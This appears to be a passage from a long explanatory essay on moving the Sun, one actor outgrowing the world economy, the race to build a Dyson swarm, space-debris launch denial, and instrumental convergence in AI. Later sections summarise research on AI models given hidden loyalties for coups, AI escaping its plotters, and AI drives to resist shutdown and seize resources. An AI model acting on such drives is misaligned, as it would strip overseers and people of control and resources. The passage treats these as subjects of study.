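| Caplan's jet | 10⁻⁹ | 32 km/s | 50 light-years |

Badescu and Cathcart find that engines driven by light could shift the Sun by 115 to 130 light-years over one orbit of the Galaxy, which takes well over 200 million years. The shift is measured from where the Sun would otherwise have been, ignoring the Galaxy's pull.

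Caplan's figure is close to the energy limit. He assumes exhaust at 0.4% of the speed of light, at which the engine has to expel about 1.7 trillion tonnes a second, more than four-fifths of what the Sun's entire output could lift. Hydrogen that returns to the Sun gives the system no net push. If the engine expels only the helium, about a quarter of the gas, the distance falls below 20 light-years unless the exhaust is faster.

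The physics of moving the Sun is ordinary. In Freethink's *Move the sun, save the earth*, the astrophysicist Jason Wright says that "Isaac Newton would have understood this paper". The planets would move with the Sun because its acceleration would be about a six-millionth of the pull that holds Earth in its orbit, though the Sun would leave its most distant comets behind.

The usual reason for moving the Sun is to escape a supernova, which Caplan says might cause a mass extinction from 10 to 100 parsecs away (33 to 330 light-years). Commenters on the Centauri Dreams article replied that a shield in front of Earth would take far less material, and doubted that anyone would start work so far in advance. One suggested moving the dangerous star instead, and another replied that this might send it toward another civilization. Centauri Dreams' *Cosmic Engineering and the Movement of Stars* (2018)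 discusses a different motive, physicist Dan Hooper's idea of gathering stars before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach.

Astronomers have looked for stars that another civilization might be moving. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia DR3 Limits on Stellar Engine Technosignatures in Nearby Stars*, studied 406,984 stars within about 650 light-years, using measurements from the Gaia space telescope. They attribute none of the motions to technology, and conclude that at most about 12 stars in a million could be accelerating across our line of sight at more than 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ metres per second squared. That threshold is 260,000 times the acceleration Caplan's engine would produce, so the search puts almost no limit on how common engines like his are.

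### What AI could change, and who would steer

Greater intelligence could bring an engine closer to these limits but could not change them. A mirror around half the Sun already produces half the maximum thrust available from light, so the best possible design would only double it. Jets leave more room for improvement. Lingam and Loeb describe the "Star Tug", a 2020 design by Alexander Svoronos that also uses the Sun's matter as propellant. At 20% efficiency, it would reach 10% of the speed of light in about ten billion years. At perfect efficiency, it would reach 27% in a few billion years.

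Even in Caplan's best case, moving the Sun one light-year would take about 140,000 years. An AI system that could keep the machinery running that long, without people and without changing its goal, might therefore matter more than one that found a better design.

Whoever controlled the swarm of collectors would also control the Sun. Lifting matter at Criswell's rate would take a tenth of the Sun's output, Caplan's engine would take most of it, and no other known source could supply nearly as much power. A court could award the Sun to someone else, but the winner could do little with it without collectors. The mirror needs no power supply, but collectors closer to the Sun would block light from reaching it and could upset the balance that holds it in place.

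If several owners shared the swarm, none of them could move the Sun far without the others, and two who disagreed about the direction could cancel each other's thrust. Star lifting, by contrast, needs only a small share of the swarm. An owner with 1% of a full swarm could lift gas about thirty times as fast as Scoggins and Kipping require, slowly dimming the Sun for everyone. The other owners would have tens of thousands of years to notice, but to stop it they would need a way to shut down collectors they did not control.

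Reactors that burned ordinary hydrogen would weaken the swarm owner's position. Jupiter contains enough hydrogen to match the Sun's output for about 70 million years, so a rival who controlled Jupiter and knew how to build such reactors would not need sunlight.

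## One country or company outgrowing the rest of the world

Taking Mercury apart or moving the Sun would require far more industry than any country has today, so control of such projects may depend on who pulls ahead on Earth first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world completely a "decisive strategic advantage". Military force is the obvious way to get one. In the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could get one through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

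### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one keeps the same proportional lead. Davidson thinks this would change once AI and robots could do both mental and physical work. A country could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output and let it build still more. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate would keep rising.

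Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. In the table, two economies start with 60 and 40 units of output and do not trade or share technology. The larger one initially grows at 3% a year.

| Years | 60kt | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Larger economy's annual growth rate |
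|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| 17 | 0.5 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 6% |
| 30 | 0.9 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
| 33 | 0.99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

By year 33, the smaller economy has nearly tripled, but it is tiny compared with the larger one. Four months later, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so real growth would have to depart from the equation before then.

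The leader can pull far ahead without anything close to infinite growth. Davidson calculates that an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If both follow the same growth path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

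### Whether growth would speed up

Most economists don't expect anything like this, as Davidson acknowledges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey, completed in February 2026, of 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 38 forecasters with strong records and 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy. In the working paper of the same name, the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. For a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists still forecast growth of only 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). At 3.5%, output doubles every 20 years, which is ten times too slow for Davidson's calculation.

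The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists estimates that AI will raise output by a total of about 1% to 45%, with most estimates covering a decade. Those estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. For AI that could do every human task, the report cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which output grows by at least 45% a year. At that rate, output doubles in less than two years, which is about the speed Davidson's argument requires. The report treats AI of that kind as outside its scope.

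The disagreement is therefore only partly about what AI will be able to do. The economists in the survey assumed very capable AI and still forecast modest growth. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson considered whether a few tasks that nobody could automate might hold back everything else, and noted that growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". His later argument about outgrowing the world holds only if the economists' forecasts are far too low.

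### Trade and self-sufficiency

Even if growth accelerated, countries would trade, and the largest trading bloc would grow fastest. That bloc might not include the largest country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with each other and had the same AI, they would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Above that level, it could refuse to trade and still pull ahead, so it could hold out for trade terms that preserved its lead.

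Davidson thinks that leading in AI could raise one country's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 72% of the total. The same increase would take China from about 20% to two-thirds. But the comparison with Britain is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and left the rest of the world with 92% of output, while the American rise would leave other countries with 28%.

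An alliance is closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output. The alliance would lose its majority if Australia left. Even if every member stayed, such a small lead would take a long time to matter. In Davidson's equation, a bloc that starts with 50.5% of output has only 55% when its growth rate has risen tenfold, and 75% when that rate has risen a hundredfold.

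No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, since every country's output would fall by the same proportion, and a fast-growing economy might recover within weeks. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate a better deal.

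This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. If the larger economy in the table fell from 60 to 20 while the smaller fell only from 40 to 20, the lead would disappear.

In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson says that an AI developer in a hurry would want help from companies like ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months to deal with a competitor. Daniel Kokotajlo answers that a superintelligence could buy ASML, steal its data or offer its suppliers more money. Davidson doubts that hacking would work, because such companies keep their secrets on offline machines and in people's heads. He expects bypassing ASML to take months, a serious setback for a developer whose whole lead may be six months.

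### Copying the leader

Davidson is most worried by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technology that already existed. Davidson also cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. Rivals could train their own models on the output of the leader's, or buy its robots and take them apart.

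A government could try to prevent this, but its own companies would want to sell abroad. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make more money by working with them. Davidson imagines American AI telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. American companies might own them, but the German government could tax what they produced.

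To stop the technology spreading, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales, including sales to fellow democracies. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort. He suggests that an alliance that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries might make that effort, or a small group that has seized power. Existing export controls on AI chips already provide some support for the alliance's aim.

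American policy in 2026 could both spread AI technology and restrict access to it. In one report, the Council of Economic Advisers says the Trump administration is seeking "global dominance through technology exports", which would tend to spread the technology. The Council also praises Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains that could become the core of a more closed bloc.

Kokotajlo thinks copying would be too slow to matter. If an AI-run economy advanced a hundred times as fast as usual, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to work out how to make its products, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also get harder, because few people would know anything worth stealing. Davidson replies that other countries would have AI as well, so copying would speed up along with invention.

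They come closer to agreement about a six-month lead. Davidson says that at the pace of progress in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, six months might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many AI researchers, who are also much smarter and think four times as fast. He accepts that Germany might then be unable to catch up by using weaker Chinese AI.

Kokotajlo and Davidson still disagree about how fast physical industry would grow. Kokotajlo expects the leader to control more than half of the world's useful physical capital before its rivals' AI catches up. Davidson thinks improvement in AI software might level off first, leaving rivals years to copy the new machines. He estimates that robot industry would double once a year early on. At that rate, it would grow by only about 40% during a six-month lead. Kokotajlo's prediction therefore depends on much faster industrial growth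 as well as better AI.

### Splits within the winning group

A majority that outgrew everyone else might later split, with most of its members outgrowing the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the winners could then do the same to the remaining 25. Six splits after the first, the winning bloc would have only two people. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

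Davidson gives four reasons why the fear of later splits might not prevent the first one. People sometimes take such risks, for example when they stage coups. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or its members might use AI to make promises they could not break. If the bloc were a single country, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the arguments about ideology and government the most convincing.

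A reader questioned whether a government could still restrain its richest people if nearly all income came from machines that a few people owned. Governments can do this now partly because they have the population behind them, but the population might then have little power to offer them. In that case, being a citizen of the winning country would protect people only for as long as the owners of the machines wanted it to.

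### Nuclear weapons

Davidson sets military force aside in his essay. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to him that this leaves out a major obstacle, because nuclear weapons let a poor country resist a rich one. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but can rarely force it to give way on anything it cares about deeply. Davidson agreed that the omission was an oversight.

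A nuclear deterrent depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who also took part in the interview, lists three ways to remove it. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. Finding the weapons is especially hard because submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. A single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads.

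One reply to Winter-Levy was that a country with such a large economic lead would eventually have the technology to overcome these problems. He and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could create a period of vulnerability if rivals did not adapt in time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also warns that a lead in AI could weaken deterrence. But a president would have to trust that an AI system had found every weapon, without being able to test the attack first.

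A country with a secure nuclear deterrent could remain independent on Earth but still get little or no share of the rest of the solar system. Threats of nuclear retaliation are most credible when a state's territory or the survival of its government is at stake. A rival that built solar collectors around the Sun would not directly threaten either, at least until the collectors began to dim the sunlight reaching Earth.

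### Claiming unowned resources

Davidson's second argument is that a country could use a temporary lead to claim resources that nobody owns yet, including the high seas and, above all, the sunlight that misses Earth. If it claimed most of the solar system's energy, it would have nearly all the resources available to any economy.

This would not necessarily make the country more dominant. If a country with 60% of world output took 60% of the new resources, its share would stay the same. Its share would grow only if arriving first gave it something extra, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

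Claiming resources in proportion to output could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 60% of Earth's resources but produces 90% of world output, because its technology makes each unit of resources six times as productive as anyone else's. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader reached them, others would catch up. The leader's share of output would fall back towards 60%. But if it had already taken 90% of the solar system's energy, its share of output would stay near 90% even after everyone had the same technology.

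Even if energy use doubled every year, it would take 44 years to reach the Sun's full output, but a lead in AI might last months. The leader would therefore have to secure most of the resources long before it could use them, or keep its advantage for decades.

### The company case

Davidson also considers whether a single AI company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its own research before anyone else did, then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. It would then control almost all the world's intellectual work, but it would still need factories and robots.

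Davidson puts the value of the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. No company could buy more than half of that, so it would have to build its own. He supposes a company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a competitor catches up. If that capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion (2⁹ times its original value), more than everyone else has.

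| Starting capital | Time available | Doubling time | Final capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1 year | $1.7 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1 month | $512 trillion |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 1 month | $16 trillion |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 17 days | about $430 trillion |

Davidson calls these starting conditions generous. The $1 trillion is about nine times private investment in AI in the United States in 2024, which the Council of Economic Advisers puts at $109 billion. He originally bet against monthly doubling because he expected physical capital to double about once a year when AI first matched people at all tasks.

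He later revised this view and now thinks the calculation should start after a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software until progress levels off. By then the company would have much better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. A reader added that the first doubling could take as long as 2.4 months if the growth rate itself doubled after every three doublings.

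In the same discussion, Davidson suggests the most plausible version involves a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and a robot population that doubles in about a month at first and then faster. As the table shows, the doubling time would have to average about 17 days for the company to succeed. Davidson finds this more plausible than he used to but would still bet against it.

A company has some advantages over a country. Its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors, whereas a government has to restrain thousands of separate businesses. But the company's own government would have to let it build enough industry to rival a state, and Davidson expects officials to have very strong national security reasons to step in.

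Kokotajlo thinks the company might persuade the government to pool the country's computing power in a single project to beat China, with the company's executives in charge and its models running on most of the chips. The government would see this as a national effort, but the company would have absorbed its competitors.

### How a small group could take over a state

A country that outgrew the rest of the world might itself be controlled by a few people. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, argues that AI could remove an old limit on power. Anyone trying to seize a state has needed soldiers, officials and other workers, who could refuse to help. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group might no longer need those people's cooperation.

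The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone at an AI developer could give its models a hidden loyalty that would remain after the army or civil service adopted the models. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking. The people involved could be heads of state, military officers or company executives.

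A group that took power this way would also have a better chance of outgrowing other countries. Davidson's main doubt about whether the United States could do so is that its companies, voters and officials might not cooperate in blocking the spread of technology. Rulers whose AI systems ran the government and much of the economy could block technology sales without having to persuade any of these groups.

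Institutions might slow such a takeover. Winter-Levy says that states rarely adopt advanced technology as soon as it is available, because they have to test it, change military doctrine and reorganise their bureaucracies. The delay would give legislators and courts time to require that military AI refuse illegal orders, and inspectors time to check it for hidden loyalties. It would help less against leaders who were already in charge of how AI was adopted and could weaken those safeguards.

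A reader of *AI-enabled coups* raised a different concern, that the plotters might lose power to their own AI systems. They would have to trust the systems to take over the state for them, and could not easily have people supervise the systems as they did it. An AI with goals of its own could help with the coup and then keep control.

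## The race to build the first Dyson swarm

A lead on Earth might last only months, but whoever held it could use that time to start building in space first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "races to grab offworld resources" among the expected challenges of rapid AI progress. Whether the Sun would end up with one owner or several depends on how much an early start helps and whether the leader could keep others from leaving Earth.

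### Three stages of competition

Jordan Stone, a space governance researcher who has worked with Forethought, divides the contest for humanity's long-term future into three stages. In the first, rivals compete for Earth's resources, and one of them might win with the most powerful AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins, they compete for the solar system, where the prize is a Dyson swarm. If several still have a share of the Sun after that, they compete for the galaxy.

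Stone guesses that the first stage will settle about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third. He rates the third so low because anyone who wanted other stars would do better to build a swarm here first, since it would power fast spacecraft and let its owner interfere with other people's departures. He thinks construction could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on progress in AI.

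The winner would not need to finish the swarm. A swarm covering 0.1% of the sky around the Sun would catch 3.8 × 10²³ watts, about 19 billion times the world's present energy supply. After the losses assumed in the Mercury model, its owner could use about six billion times that supply. A swarm that grows by doubling from one square kilometre would reach 0.1% coverage after 45 of the 55 doublings needed to complete it.

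### What a head start is worth

Stone expects a large first-mover advantage partly because, as in the Mercury model, most of the growth comes in the last few years. Two competitors who started at slightly different times would both look insignificant for decades, and then the earlier one would pull far ahead. In Stone's example, the earlier one has about five times as much energy as the later one after 36 years. At the eight-month doubling time the Mercury model implies, a fivefold advantage corresponds to a lead of about a year and a half.

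The gap between the two swarms exists before the late surge makes it obvious. As with lunar factories, two swarms that double at the same rate keep the same size ratio, 2^(L/T), where L is the lead and T the doubling time. Once the two together surround the Sun, no sunlight is left for either to grow, and the later swarm is left with the smaller share. The table gives the leader's share at that point, assuming that both started with the same equipment and neither interfered with the other.

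| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 51% | 52% | 67% |
| 6 months | 59% | 63% | 98% |
| 1 year | 67% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 5 years | 97% | 99% | virtually all |

If the swarms doubled in size every eight months, a competitor that started a year late would still get about a quarter of the Sun's output, or roughly five trillion times the world's present energy supply. It would get almost none of that output if they doubled every month.

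Slow growth also gives a late starter time to win with better technology. Over 55 doublings, a rival that cut the doubling time from eight months to seven would save 55 months, enough to finish before a leader who had started four years earlier. If the leader's swarm doubled every month, it would be finished in less than five years, and a rival four years behind would have to double every four days to catch up. So the more AI speeds up industry, the more the outcome depends on who starts first.

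### The price of catching up

A late starter could also try to catch up by spending more. Stone estimates that a leader's collector area would be about 80 times its original size after four years and 150 times after five. If the leader began by spending $500 million, a rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match it, and one who noticed after five years would have to spend $75 billion. Stone adds that the rival might be unable to manufacture and launch that much equipment in time, however much it spent.

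The $500 million figure is an illustration, and nobody knows what the first self-sufficient factory would cost. But even $40 billion is less than half of what private investors put into American AI in 2024, so a large company or government could afford it. If growth continued at the pace of the fifth year, the price would pass $1 trillion after about nine years. Launches and robots would probably get cheaper meanwhile, which would help the late starter.

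### Building in secret

Stone suggests that a builder might keep rivals from responding by posing as an asteroid mining company for many years. Astronomers struggle to find even asteroids hundreds of metres across, and very thin collectors would be almost invisible from the side. The Sun would hide anything on the opposite side of Earth's orbit. If someone saw the collectors, the company could say that they only powered its mines. Stone gives this about a 20% chance of working, and doesn't expect it to work for long.

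Hiding the collectors themselves would be hard. A working collector has to face the Sun, so it can't stay edge-on to Earth as both move along their orbits. It also gives off heat. A hundred square kilometres of collectors would catch as much sunlight as an asteroid 11 kilometres across, far larger than the ones astronomers miss. The swarm would reach that size in fewer than seven of its 55 doublings. A telescope elsewhere in the solar system could look for collectors hidden from Earth behind the Sun.

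Hiding the collectors' purpose would be easier, since a mining company really would need a lot of power. In a scenario Stone describes, one or two companies openly come to dominate asteroid mining. One of them, which has kept its plans for the mines secret, then starts making collectors from the material it mines. Its existing equipment and claims put it about five years ahead of everyone else.

The commenter who likened today's space research to a medieval blacksmith doubted that anyone could get to that point secretly, because the effort would be too large to hide. The commenter also doubted that one actor could stay dominant forever, because sending power and data between planets is difficult and radiation causes constant damage.

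### Collectors that block the light

Even if several owners began with a share of the Sun's light, Stone doubts they would all keep it. An owner could build closer to the Sun and shade the collectors farther out. The others could then build closer still, until the collectors melted or cooling them became impractical. The owner whose collectors handled heat best might end up with most of the light.

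Building the swarm closer to the Sun also saves material. Surrounding the Sun at a tenth of Earth's distance takes a hundredth of the area it would take at Earth's distance. But a complete swarm there would run at about 970°C if all the energy it caught became heat. At about a twentieth of Earth's distance, it would be nearly hot enough to melt iron.

Shading rivals' collectors would do little harm until late in the race. Inner collectors orbit faster than outer ones, so they cannot stay in front of a chosen target. If an owner's collectors cover 1% of the sky, rivals whose collectors are spread all around the Sun lose about 1% of their light. To block half their light, the owner would have to cover half the sky. Rivals who kept all their collectors in one narrow belt would be easier to shade, since an inner belt in the same plane could block much of their light with far fewer collectors.

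Stone's argument assumes that effective rules prevent conflict in space. Without such rules, he thinks a leader with five times as much energy could destroy the second swarm with lasers or missiles, although he is unsure exactly how. But a weaker rival might be able to set off a chain of collisions in the leader's swarm, and that threat might protect its share of the Sun, much as a nuclear deterrent would on Earth.

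### Whether rivals would fall behind

Daniel Kokotajlo agrees with Stone that a one-year head start would be decisive, but he doesn't expect rivals with the same technology to start a year apart. Machines that could copy themselves in space could presumably also do so on Earth, so everyone who had them would already be racing to expand. Waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century.

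Kokotajlo's reply makes shared ownership more likely only if several rivals develop the technology at almost the same time. But he expects the leading AI developer to advance too quickly for others to copy its machines in time. If swarms doubled every month, as in his calculation for Mercury, a six-month lead would give the leader 98% of the Sun.

Stone responds that a country with a weaker economy might still win by concentrating on space while stronger countries built up industry on Earth. It might succeed if it already had equipment in space, invested more than others thought sensible, or had rivals too busy struggling for survival to compete. He argues that no economy on Earth could match a Dyson swarm, but says that even if he controlled a swarm, he would still fear a superintelligence on Earth.

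Tom Davidson questions whether the second stage adds much, because he thinks Earth has so much room for economic growth that one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage without leaving it. Waste heat would not necessarily prevent this. In an example from his essay on outgrowing the world, the larger economy reaches 98% of total output when that total has grown about sixtyfold. If energy use grew by the same factor, its heat would warm Earth by less than a degree.

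Stone accepts that the second stage may not matter much. It would matter more if nuclear weapons kept smaller countries independent, because those countries might still be able to launch rockets. A leader who wanted the Sun to itself would then have to stop them.

### Keeping others on Earth

The United States is the country best placed to lock others out. In an interview that Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter introduced on 10 November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. They also discuss whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. The advantages they consider include scarce orbits, more chances to test and improve designs, experience with robots in space, and the use of material that doesn't come from Earth.

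With 99% of launch capacity, the United States could send up 99 times as much equipment as everyone else combined. But once machines could copy themselves, the others would need fewer than seven doublings to reach the size at which the American industry began. The American lead would be nearly seven years if industry doubled every year, but less than seven months if it doubled every month. Launch capacity could also help determine who runs AI in orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) says it would be "a fairly big deal" for AI governance if a meaningful share of new computing moved there.

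Whoever leads the race might try to make their advantage permanent by blocking others' launches, perhaps with space debris. Fin Moorhouse examined whether debris could trap people on Earth, accidentally or deliberately, in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note that looks about two decades ahead.

Moorhouse first estimates the risk that debris destroys a rocket passing through low orbit on its way to deep space. The expected number of fatal collisions is E = nσvT, where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ the rocket's cross-section, v its speed relative to the debris and T the time it spends in low orbit. The chance of getting through is e^(−E). He assumes a cross-section of 100 square metres and a crossing of 500 seconds, and infers the amount of dangerous debris from how often it destroys satellites. He estimates that about one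 launch in two million would be lost at present. The risk is this low because the rocket spends only minutes in low orbit, while satellites stay there for years.

In an accidental cascade, known as Kessler syndrome, collisions create fragments that cause further collisions. Forethought's simplest model is dN/dt = L − λN + βN², where N is the number of objects in orbit, L is the number added each year, λ is the share that leaves orbit each year, and β measures how readily collisions create new objects. N never levels off if L is greater than λ²/(4β). With 3,000 new objects a year, 5% leaving and β at one in a million, the total grows more than tenfold within 35 years. If 12% leave each year instead, the total levels off at about 35,000 objects.

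The model shows how much Starmind would depend on avoiding collisions. If satellites stay in orbit for five years on average, λ is 0.2, and the same value of β allows at most 10,000 new satellites a year. SpaceX would need 200,000 a year to maintain a million. β would have to be at least 20 times lower to allow that many, though this comparison is rough because the model treats all of low orbit as one region. Moorhouse notes that better steering, tracking and shielding could reduce β.

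He thinks a cascade is more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if collision avoidance and debris cleanup improve little and operators keep breaking disposal rules. But even a severe cascade would barely hinder rockets leaving Earth. In his pessimistic case, low orbit becomes 500,000 times as dangerous for a rocket as it is now. Each launch then has an average of 0.25 fatal collisions and a 78% chance of success, which raises the cost of a successful departure by about 28%. Few people would board such a rocket, but an owner sending robots might accept the losses.

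Satellites would fare far worse. Forethought's pessimistic case implies a rate of about 100 fatal collisions a year for a typical satellite in low orbit, which would therefore last less than four days. Governments could lose the satellites they use to detect missile launches and check compliance with arms-control treaties. Moorhouse worries that this would make a nuclear first strike more tempting.

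Moorhouse is more concerned about someone creating debris deliberately, especially after establishing a self-sufficient industry beyond Earth. That actor would no longer need to launch through low orbit, so the debris would mainly hold back its rivals. But preparations on the necessary scale would be hard to hide, and other countries could attack the launch sites, form a coalition or send their own spacecraft before debris blocked their path. An actor strong enough to defeat all of them could probably dominate Earth directly. Moorhouse finds it more plausible that a rogue state would threaten other countries' satellites, though he is unsure why it would prefer this to other ways of causing widespread damage.

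Shielding rockets works better than launching more of them. With ten expected fatal collisions per launch, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance that one got through. If shielding stopped nine-tenths of those collisions, two launches would give better than even odds. The International Space Station already uses a thin outer layer that breaks up small fragments before they reach the main wall. Forethought estimates that similar protection for a Falcon 9 rocket would weigh about 10 tons, some of which its existing walls could provide. If the outer layer failed to break up the fragments, the rocket would need about 75 tons of shielding, more than twice its empty weight. Larger rockets would need less shielding relative to their size, because surface area grows more slowly than volume.

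Inspecting payloads could stop an attack before it began. Launch companies and satellite makers already check what they send up, mostly to prevent failures and satisfy insurers. But Moorhouse thinks a destructive device would still be too easy to conceal, and he favours stricter inspections. He suggests countries could verify one another's payloads under an agreement similar to those for nuclear materials. He is unsure whether governments would enforce such a system and how well shielding would work in practice.

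Moorhouse warns in a shorter Forethought account, *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, that there may be much better ways to block launches than debris, and says militaries have very likely considered some of them for stopping nuclear missiles. Unlike debris, weapons that can choose their targets would spare the leader's own satellites. Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, includes interceptors in orbit. A climbing rocket is fragile, so interceptors designed for missiles might also work against space launches. But they would have to be spread around the planet, and a rival could launch many rockets at once from a place where only a few interceptors were within range.

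The interview that Forethought introduced also covers ways rivals might respond, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them. In that case, other countries' chances of claiming a share of the Sun would depend partly on continued American restraint.

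## If the AI itself takes the Sun: would it leave Earth any light?

Any country or company that raced to capture the Sun's energy would rely on AI systems to run its mines, launchers and collectors. If those systems pursued their own goals, the owner would still hold legal title, but the AI would control the equipment and decide who got the sunlight. Some writers on AI risk expect the AI to keep all of it, including the tiny share that reaches Earth.

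### Why almost any goal calls for energy

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal, such as a robot that plays chess, could still do harm. In the transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, which need not involve any feelings. The robot can't play chess if somebody switches it off, so preventing that serves its goal. More computers and electricity would also help. Omohundro listed space, time, free energy and matter as useful for almost all goals. He called tendencies such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

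Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not be kind or wise. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include gathering resources, staying in operation and improving technology. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the two claims to argue that creating a superintelligence might by default end in existential catastrophe.

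Bostrom argues that even an AI without rivals would have reason to gather more than a modest amount of resources, though it would lack the concern for status that often drives people to gather wealth. Advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any use, and self-replicating machines could collect more of both with very little effort. Even an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use the rest of the solar system to build computers to plan for that region and defences to protect it. He allows for exceptions, such as an AI that lacks the technology to gather resources easily, or one that starts after its rivals have already claimed everything.

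### What the formal model proves

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the argument mathematically. Its model divides the universe into separate regions, with region i in state sᵢ. The agent's resources determine what it can do in each region, and its actions can use up or produce resources. The agent chooses the sequence of actions that maximizes U = ΣUᵢ(sᵢ), the sum of the scores it gives to each region's final state.

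Suppose people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that the region adds the same amount to the agent's score whatever happens there. Suppose also that the agent can get resources from the region by a method that returns at least as much as it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy it took to make them. According to the first theorem, if this method fits with one of the agent's best overall plans, at least one best plan takes resources from the region. According to the second, if those resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.

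The third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Let Δ be the most that the region's state can add to or subtract from the agent's score. Let u be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources, and v a score it can get elsewhere with them. If v > u + Δ, every best plan still takes resources from the region. Slight concern therefore protects people only if it outweighs what the agent would gain from those resources.

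The theorems count any action that brings in something new as taking resources, which could include a fair trade, and they do not show that the agent strips the region bare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get that result from a toy example, in which each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a bit, and its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If it is indifferent to a region and has enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it burns all the region's bits, or all but one. If it cares about the region, it sets as many bits as it can to 1 and burns nearly all the rest. In both cases, residents who preferred some other pattern of bits lose it.

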